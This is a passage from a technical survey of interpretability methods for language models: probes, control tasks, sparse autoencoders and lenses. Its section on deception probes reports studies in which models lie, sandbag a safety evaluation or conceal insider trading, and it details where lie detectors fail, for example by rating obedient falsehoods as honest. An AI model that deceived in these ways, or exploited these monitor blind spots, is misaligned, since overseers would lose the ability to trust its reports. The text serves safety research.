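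Checks that take less work are useful but rule out fewer alternative explanations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for its probe, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The paper concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness. The comparison shows that length and special characters alone can't explain the score, but phrasing, topic and layout still could.

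The direction also depends on how the instruction is worded. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) built directions for evaluation awareness from several phrasings. Directions from different phrasings were much less similar than directions from the same phrasing and separate halves of the data. Changing the phrasing also changed which models appeared most aware. Averaging over several phrasings can fix this problem, but adding more test questions can't.

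A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separated truth from falsehood for every kind of statement they tested. Adding such a direction to the model's activations made its answers slightly worse, whereas adding directions specific to one kind of statement made it more confident in the correct answer. The general directions may therefore indicate truth well even though the model doesn't use them to answer.

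### Control tasks

Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to test whether activations contained parts of speech, sentence length and other properties of language. When a probe succeeded, it was often unclear whether the activations already contained the property or the classifier had learned to compute it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept it fixed, so that "run" might count as an adjective wherever it appeared. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference

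selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

then shows how much of a probe's success goes beyond its capacity to memorise. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe labelled real parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and random ones with 71.2 per cent. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone they were equally good, but their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5. This is one reason why most researchers still prefer linear probes.

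Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. The first layer may have looked better only because its activations made it easier to identify the word the model was reading.

Activations contain some information about the random labels, although the method assumes they contain none. Each label depends only on the identity of the word, and the activation contains that identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model, and this approach reached 74 per cent accuracy on a control task. It would have been the worst method in the comparison if judged by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

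Researchers now adapt control tasks to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will help it answer a question directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that only position can help predict them. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

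A control task detects only the shortcut it was designed to test for. The probe in *Rift* would have passed a test with random labels, because detecting the fiction game doesn't help predict random labels.

### A probe for strategic deception

The best-known probe for a safety concept comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research. They trained a logistic regression on activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B, using truncated facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Bajwa and Poesio later borrowed this design.

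The tests were much more realistic than the training data. In one, the model had traded on inside information and concealed it. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The third was the Roleplaying set, on which Apollo's probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio's probe for the 8-billion-parameter model later reached 0.706 on the same set. They attribute the gap to model size, but size probably doesn't explain all of it. For the high-stakes probe, moving from an 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one raised the AUROC only from 0.887 to 0.916.

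A deployed probe also needs a threshold above which it flags a response. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs for a false positive rate of 1 per cent and reported a recall, the share of deceptive responses flagged, of at least 96 per cent. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so 1 per cent of harmless responses should have an average above the threshold. The code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless responses and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of individual tokens scored above it. With the correct threshold, recall on Roleplaying fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

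Recall fell, so the correct threshold must be higher. This may be because some short harmless responses have high averages but contribute few tokens to the pool. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC of 0.964, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe ranks responses well, but at a low false positive rate it catches far fewer lies than originally reported.

### Lies unlike the training examples

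In later tests, such probes often failed on other kinds of lying. Liars' Bench (2025) contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that on one of these datasets, built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of this failure. Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of the underlying questions have wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

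The clearest pattern in the failures is that probes tend to score obedient responses as honest. In most training data, the honest response is also the one a well-behaved assistant would give. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two by asking Llama 3.3 70B simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and requiring the answer in square brackets. The correct answer used round brackets, "(13)", while the wrong one used square brackets as instructed, "[11]". Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.170, meaning it rated the wrong but obedient answer as more honest in 83 per cent of comparisons.

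They also prompted models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes did well when the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed the label. The table shows the AUROC for probes trained on different data for the same model.

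| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to lie (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
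| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. The added questions make obedience and truth conflict during training, so tracking obedience no longer helps the probe. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data around that problem. The result with the character prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other confusions probably remain. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

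Ying and colleagues found a related weakness in probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well to the other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that case, the researchers labelled true statements as the lies because they break the pretence. That choice is debatable, but reversing the labels would give about 0.45, which is no better.

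A probe trained on all these kinds of lie together did well on each one. This shows that a common direction exists, but the probe might still fail to recognise a kind of lie that was missing from its training data. More varied data does not reliably help either. When Cooney and colleagues tried a more varied set of instructions for Apollo's method, the median accuracy across 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

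The lies that matter most for safety would come from a model's training rather than from a prompt. To imitate such lies, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but says that it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The median for Apollo's method was 0.52 on lies of this sort, compared with 0.85 on prompted lies from the same underlying models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two.

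Apollo's method did just as badly on an ordinary model prompted to keep the secret about gender as on the models trained to keep it, so this kind of lie was a problem for the method even without training. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model and lost much of that accuracy only on the trained models.

It is hard to do better without examples that are certainly deceptive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have them. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without any representation of what Alice will believe. A model in a fictional scenario may be acting a part, and a prompt can change what a model believes, which would make its false statement sincere. Cooney and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by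 keeping only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. Their test therefore leaves out lies that the written reasoning doesn't reveal, which are the ones an auditor would most need a probe to detect.

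## Reading with a sparse dictionary

A probe can find a concept only if someone has collected examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of directions, needs no labels and can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. However, its dictionary may omit concepts or split them in misleading ways.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

SAEs build on the superposition hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. The directions for so many concepts can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. But if only a few concepts are present at any one token, it should be possible to work out which ones.

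An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of strengths z, with one number for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is the direction of one entry. Researchers collect activations from one layer over a large body of text and adjust both parts to minimise

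average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Penalizing the number of active entries would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Every d must also have a length of one. Otherwise, halving all the strengths and doubling all the directions would lower the penalty without making the description any sparser.

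### One activation, split into entries

In a small example, activations have three numbers and the dictionary has four entries. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a middle layer produces h = (2, 5, 0.5). The encoder here takes the dot product of h with each entry's direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Entry | Direction d | d · h | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "body parts" | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
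| "spider" | (0, 1, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "weather" | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −5.2 | 0 |
| "French" | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −2.6 | 0 |

The reading is "spider" at strength 5 and "body parts" at strength 2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 5, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.5). The error's squared length is less than 1 per cent of the activation's, but the list of entries doesn't show what information the error contains.

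The penalty also shrinks the strengths. With λ = 1, lowering "spider" from 5 to 4.5 reduces the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 to the squared error, and 4.5 gives the lowest total. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry and leaves any strength above it unchanged. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million entries.

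### Giving the entries names

Training produces a direction for each dictionary entry but no name. The usual way to label an entry is to collect the passages where it is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. To check the label, researchers give it to a model along with some new passages, and the model predicts how strongly the entry responds to each. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Neuronpedia publishes such labels for Gemma Scope.

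Some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an entry that separated items connected with Italy from others with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other labels are right but too broad. An entry labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

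An average score over all the labels can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that some entries are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and often make no sense to people. These entries barely affect the average over a large dictionary, but they appear often when someone uses the SAE to read a sentence. The team recommends weighting each label's score by how often its entry is active.

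### Missing, split and absorbed concepts

Even with perfect labels, the dictionary may not divide activations the way the model does. Suppose texts about tarantulas usually produce the activation (3, 4, 0). The dictionary above can represent this as 3 × "body parts" + 4 × "spider". A single entry with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a strength of 5 gives the same activation and lowers the penalty from 7λ to 5λ. If such texts are common enough, training will tend to create this "tarantula" entry. The "spider" entry then stays at zero on texts about tarantulas, although it is active on texts about other spiders.

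A dictionary entry can fail to respond to some examples of its concept because a more specific entry covers them, which researchers call absorption. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, an entry for words starting with S doesn't respond to "short" because the separate entry for "short" already includes part of the starts-with-S direction. A linear probe for the same concept can reveal the gap by responding to inputs that the entry misses. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into several entries. Splitting "bank" into "investment bank" and "river bank" is helpful, but the word can also be split into entries that merely detect it in different contexts, which isn't helpful.

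The dictionary also depends on chance. If researchers train the same SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the entries come out the same. Frequent, clear concepts tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Safety researchers are often interested in rare concepts, so the absence of a "deception" entry from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

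Good reconstruction doesn't rule out any of these problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four recent kinds of SAE on artificial data made from known directions. The SAEs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, yet three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, but the true directions in a real model are unknown, so this test can't be run there.

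### Can an SAE replace a probe?

Because the correct set of concepts is unknown, one way to evaluate SAEs is to test them on a task with known answers. If the dictionary entries correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should have fewer chances to learn coincidental patterns in the training data than a probe on the whole activation. It might then do better with little training data or on unfamiliar texts.

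Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, passed the last token's activation through an SAE and kept the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression on those entries, called the SAE probe, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activation, including ordinary logistic regression.

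The comparison simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data was slightly lower than when SAE probes weren't available. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve average performance with as few as two training examples, or when only 5 per cent of the examples belonged to one class.

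Validation data is a poor guide when its labels are wrong or later texts differ from it, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression under those conditions. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage when they flipped up to half of the training labels. It often did worse on eight datasets with altered test texts, such as texts in another language. One of these failures occurred because the living-room entry responds to an English phrase, so a classifier that relies on it can't carry over to French.

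An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs when the classifier used each entry's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when they added attention probes, which also use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

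Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (additions meant to get round a model's refusals). Others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting its words. The final test used prompts from other sources and new jailbreaks. A linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE entry could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data, where the team had expected it to do better.

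They then trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of the originals. Its performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data. The SAE had therefore failed to rebuild some of the information that identifies harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between the SAE and the linear probe.

It is less clear what we can conclude about SAEs in general from this failure. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of entries for it. Or the dictionary may lack the right entries. It may also represent accidental clues as cleanly as real ones, so that restricting a classifier to a few entries doesn't exclude the accidental ones. The team thought a mixture of these explanations was likely, and gave research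 on improving SAEs a lower priority.

### How much is the fault of the labels?

These experiments used labelled examples to choose the SAE entries. Someone using an SAE for discovery can rely only on the automatic labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both situations in *AxBench*. At two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. The test included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. Methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept.

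| Method | Labelled examples? | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model about the text | No | 0.929 |
| SAE entry chosen with the examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Counting words in the text | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | No | 0.695 |

The SAE scored only 0.695 even though the concepts came from its dictionary's own labels, which suggests that many entries don't reliably respond to what their labels describe. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to find a better entry for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, so most of the deficit came from the labels rather than the directions. They also note that the automatic labels favour particular words over abstract ideas. Counting words did almost as well as the better-chosen entries, so the benchmark provides little evidence about concepts that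 lack obvious vocabulary, such as deception.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found support for the view that better labels would help. They named SAE entries using the tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, an entry was named "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom elsewhere. They then fixed each entry at a high strength while Gemma-2-9B wrote, and rated how well the text incorporated the topic. For several forums, steering with these entries did about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in *AxBench*, where SAEs had been far behind. Prompting still did better.

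Jørgensen and Hansen measured how much an entry influences what the model writes, not how well it detects a concept. They also kept only the 50 best matches between entries and tags, and tuned the strength separately for each. Their experiment therefore shows that some entries have an accurate name and affect the output, but not how many concepts have such an entry. The method can also find only topics that somebody has already tagged, which removes part of the appeal of using an SAE.

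### The case for keeping dictionaries

Companies that build on SAEs dispute how much the negative results mean. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, on finding personal information in text, argues that most tests used clean labels and texts much like the training data, so they may underrate how well SAEs work in real use. This is a fair criticism of some tests, but Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted their labels to test this, and both they and the DeepMind team tested on unfamiliar texts. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the experiments on 113 tasks, concedes that some future kind of SAE might be useful even if current ones have not been.

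A stronger argument is that SAEs are better suited to discovering which concepts are present than to detecting a known one. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for the first task and probes for the second. The DeepMind team's SAE, for example, revealed a flaw in the team's own data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before training any probes, so part of the linear probe's near-perfect score on new data may be due to the SAE.

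Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two datasets. On a task of telling human text from ChatGPT's, an entry for full stops and other punctuation scored 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, one entry often failed to match the marks, and a vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of them. The researchers could also find both faults with ordinary probes, by looking at the texts on which the probes scored highest. The SAE's advantage here is mostly convenience, because its entries already have labels and example passages, whereas a probe gives a single direction that somebody has to investigate from scratch. This also makes SAEs a natural tool for the automated agents that audit models.

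### What a dictionary contains that a lens doesn't

Like sparse dictionaries, lenses don't need a concept chosen in advance, so they are a closer alternative than probes for discovering concepts. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much lenses and dictionaries overlap by treating each SAE entry's direction as an activation and applying the Jacobian lens to it. If the direction lines up with a few J-lens vectors, a few tokens score far above the rest of the vocabulary; otherwise, the scores are more spread out. They measured this difference with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a few extreme values.

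Many entries with high kurtosis are active just before the model outputs a particular word, so the researchers set those aside. The remaining entries were for abstract ideas that the model could name but wasn't about to. One of them was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and the lens decoded it as "limits", "Limit" and "lím". These entries became more common from about 38 per cent of the model's depth, where the Jacobian lens starts to work, but never made up more than about 15 per cent of the dictionary.

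The least aligned entries mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another to section headings in academic papers. The lens returned tokens unrelated to what these entries responded to. The 15 per cent figure is only a rough estimate, because it depends on the kurtosis threshold and because SAE entries can combine things that a model represents separately. It is consistent with the finding that J-lens vectors account for at most a tenth of the variance in activations.

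A dictionary can therefore cover information that a lens can't show. For example, it might have entries for the running character count that the Jacobian lens missed, or for a trigger for bad behaviour that depends on a text's format rather than its meaning. The lens can provide a second check on an entry's label, but only if the entry aligns with the lens. For other entries, the passages where they are active are a better guide.

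The wider coverage makes readings longer and noisier. One of the Gemma dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 114 active entries per token. If 15 per cent of those stood for nameable ideas, an auditor would have to pick out about 17 entries from nearly a hundred others. The real number could be lower, because in the Anthropic model the aligned entries were active more strongly but less often than average over much of the range where the lens works. Sorting the entries by kurtosis would shorten the list, but it would also hide whatever the lens can't read.

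The aligned entries may describe some concepts better than the lens does. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the model's MLP blocks and measured the size of the output. The blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and barely amplified the less aligned half of the SAE entries. In the layers soon after the lens becomes readable, the blocks amplified the most aligned 1 per cent of entries even more than the J-lens vectors. This is probably because an SAE entry can represent a concept that has no one-token name. Real activations combine many directions, so the amplification may differ in normal use.

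## Testing whether a reading is faithful

A reading is faithful if it names something that the activation carries and the model uses. A lens returns a list of words for any activation, so a sensible word at the top isn't enough to show that the reading is faithful. Researchers test a method by checking whether it finds a concept that the model should be computing, by removing that concept's direction from the activation, and by replacing the concept with another to see whether the output changes as predicted. Replacement is the most informative test, but all three can mislead without the right controls.

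### Finding a concept that should be there

The simplest test uses prompts where the model should work out a known concept before reaching its answer. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of such prompts. The concept is always a single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and they chose one position in each prompt to look for it.

| Prompt set | What the lens should find |
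|---|---|
| Multi-hop | An unstated linking fact, such as "spider" |
| Association | The unstated subject of a short passage, such as an emotion or a genre |
| Multilingual | The meaning or the language involved in a task that crosses languages |
| Order of operations | An intermediate result in a calculation |
| Poetry | A rhyme for the end of the next line |
| Typo | The correct spelling of a misspelt word |

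A lens's score depends on each concept's best rank at any layer. The score is the area under a curve showing the share of concepts whose best rank is in the top k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* uses the same prompts and lets k run from 1 to 100. A concept whose best rank is 10 then scores 0.5, because log 10 is half of log 100.

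A lens's recovery score needs to be compared with a control, because a lens gets an attempt at every layer and even a bad one will sometimes succeed. *Residual Streams Read* measures this effect in Mamba models, which carry information along the text in a recurrent state instead of using attention. On the poetry prompts, a Jacobian lens for this state scored 0.101, but it still scored about 0.05 when the researchers scrambled the numbers in the state, so about half of the score did not depend on what the state contained.

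*How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses the six sets as a benchmark but reports the median of the best ranks. A lens can have a good median while failing completely on almost half of the prompts.

### Removing the concept

If the model uses "spider" to reach "8", removing "spider" from the activation should affect the answer. With v as the concept's direction, scaled to a length of one, the ablated activation is

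h′ = h − (h · v) v.

Suppose that the direction for "spider" is (1, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is five parts "spider" and one part "ant":

h = 5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8).

Ablating "spider" leaves an activation of (0, 0.8). The dot product with "ant" falls from 4.0 to 0.64, even though "ant" was not the target. Directions for related words usually overlap, so a change in the output may come from losing a related concept. It may also come from general damage, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing or adding random directions of the same size.

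A small effect is also hard to interpret. Nanda points out that a Jacobian lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it may leave much of the concept in place. Nanda and two students saw something like this in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Ablating the directions for these tokens had little effect. Subtracting a larger amount of them made the model miss a pun about a boiled egg being "hard to beat" and recommend eggs for their nutrition instead. The model may have needed those directions to notice the pun, but strong subtraction can also damage an activation in other ways. The researchers had also picked the prompts by hand.

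The strength of an ablation can change what the test measures. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiplied the subtracted component by a strength α of 1, 3, 5 or 10 and reported the result for whichever α changed the answer's probability most. Only α = 1 removes the component. At α = 10, the activation has nine times the original component in the opposite direction. An effect at that strength can show that pushing against a direction changes the answer, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on that direction.

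### Swapping it for another

Gurnee and colleagues' swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix V, and V⁺ as its pseudoinverse, the procedure is

c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where c holds the two amounts and σ exchanges them. In the toy example, c is (5, 1). The dot products would have been 5.6 and 4.0, which makes "ant" look almost as strong as "spider" because the directions overlap. After the swap, the activation is 1 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4).

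On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations at every position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top output from "8" to "6". This is much better evidence than an ablation, because damaging the activation might stop the model from answering "8", but there is no particular reason it would make the model answer "6", the number of legs on an ant. On 50 prompts with one hidden step, the swap made the predicted answer the top output in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

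Some individual cases are more persuasive than these averages because the predicted change is further from the swapped word. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also determined the word before it. In another experiment, the prompt gave a history of choices ending in A and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging them reversed the model's choice between A and B. Nanda found this case especially convincing because there is no obvious reason for the model to represent such a decision at a full stop unless later steps use it.

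A swap can also appear to succeed when it has failed. In *Residual Streams Read*, replacing Brazil with Mexico should have changed the answer to a question about language to "Spanish". On questions like this, the edited models often answered with the replacement concept itself, here "Mexico". Such answers show that the edit made the model more likely to say a word, but not that any later step used the concept. Counting only how often the swapped-in word appears doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

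Swapping the amounts of two concepts in an activation can weaken the concept it was meant to strengthen. If an activation has one part "spider" and two parts "ant", replacing "spider" with "ant" this way reduces "ant". *Residual Streams Read* introduces an edit that always moves the activation towards the new concept. The edit made all five models tested more likely to name that concept when asked, but it didn't consistently help with questions that required a further step.

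The result also depends on the strength of the swap and the layers it covers. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, for example France for China, across questions about topics such as capitals, languages and continents. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Neuronpedia reports that on smaller open models, a swap is easy to overdo and needs fewer layers to work. Adjusting both settings until the answer changes makes a good demonstration but a weak test, so it is better to choose them beforehand on separate prompts.

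Most failures in the 192 trials involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. Number words were the worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens reads, or it may represent "three" along a direction that doesn't match the token.

### Ruling out the answer itself

Even a correct prediction has another possible explanation. Suppose that a model represents Paris as the sum of a direction for France and a direction for "capital city". On a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could find both in parallel and add them up. Swapping France for China would then give

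(France + capital) − France + China = China + capital,

which is Beijing. The answer changes as predicted, although the model never went from the country to its capital. The simpler version of the worry is that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that the swap inserts some "6" directly.

The control swaps the answers, "8" for "6", and compares the layers at which each swap works. If the intermediate swap worked only because it contained part of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

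The order of the readings supports this. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answers 49. The lens gave 21 as its top reading at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced activations at different depths and found that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it. Nanda gives this finding extra weight because some of the evidence confirming it used directions found without the Jacobian lens.

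### How three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues put the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens through the same tests.

| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the known concept | Second | Worst | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of ablating the concept on multi-hop prompts | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
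| Swaps that give the predicted answer | Fewer | Fewer | Most, on three sizes of model |
| Predicting the model's next token | Second through most of the network | Best at every layer | Worst through most of the network |

The Jacobian lens was modestly better than the logit lens at finding concepts in the multi-hop and association sets, and much better in the other four. The tuned lens found almost nothing in the association and poetry sets. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the subject of the text.

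Prediction scores penalize correct readings of intermediate concepts, as the tuned lens's training does. The last row therefore doesn't necessarily show a defect in the Jacobian lens, and prediction scores are a poor way to choose a method for reading such concepts.

The same team designed the Jacobian lens and the prompts, and the prompts favour the kind of concept the lens is meant to read, so its advantage may be smaller than it appears. This affects the causal tests less, because the success of a swap is measured by the model's answer.

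### A small part of the activation with much of the effect

J-lens vectors account for only a small part of an activation, so the rest might carry the same concepts and affect the output just as much. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first built a representation of each concept without using the lens. They gave the model the request "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into the closest weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, and a remainder. The weighted sum accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

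In the test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They swapped that item for another along each kind of vector, scaling all the changes to the same size, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

| Vector used for the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector that J-lens vectors capture | 59% |
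| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

Scaling makes the comparison fair per unit of change, but in the original vector the rest is almost four times as long as the captured part. It might therefore matter more in normal use than 5 per cent suggests. The researchers partly addressed this possibility by repeating their planted-thought experiment with each part. The rest of the vector produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

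They also checked whether the small remaining effect still passed through the J-space, because a later layer might detect the concept in the leftover part and write it back in the form that the lens reads. When they held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values at every layer, the 5 per cent fell to zero.

This result is partly circular, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a model say certain words, and the test was whether the model said those words. A version in which the concept is an unstated intermediate step avoids most of this problem, because the model has to output something else. The researchers represented each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. J-lens vectors captured 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the part they captured gave the predicted answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts,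 about the same as swapping J-lens vectors directly. Swapping the rest worked in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the J-lens amounts were held fixed. The rest therefore matters more in reasoning than in naming, but mostly through the part that the lens can read.

### Information the lens doesn't show

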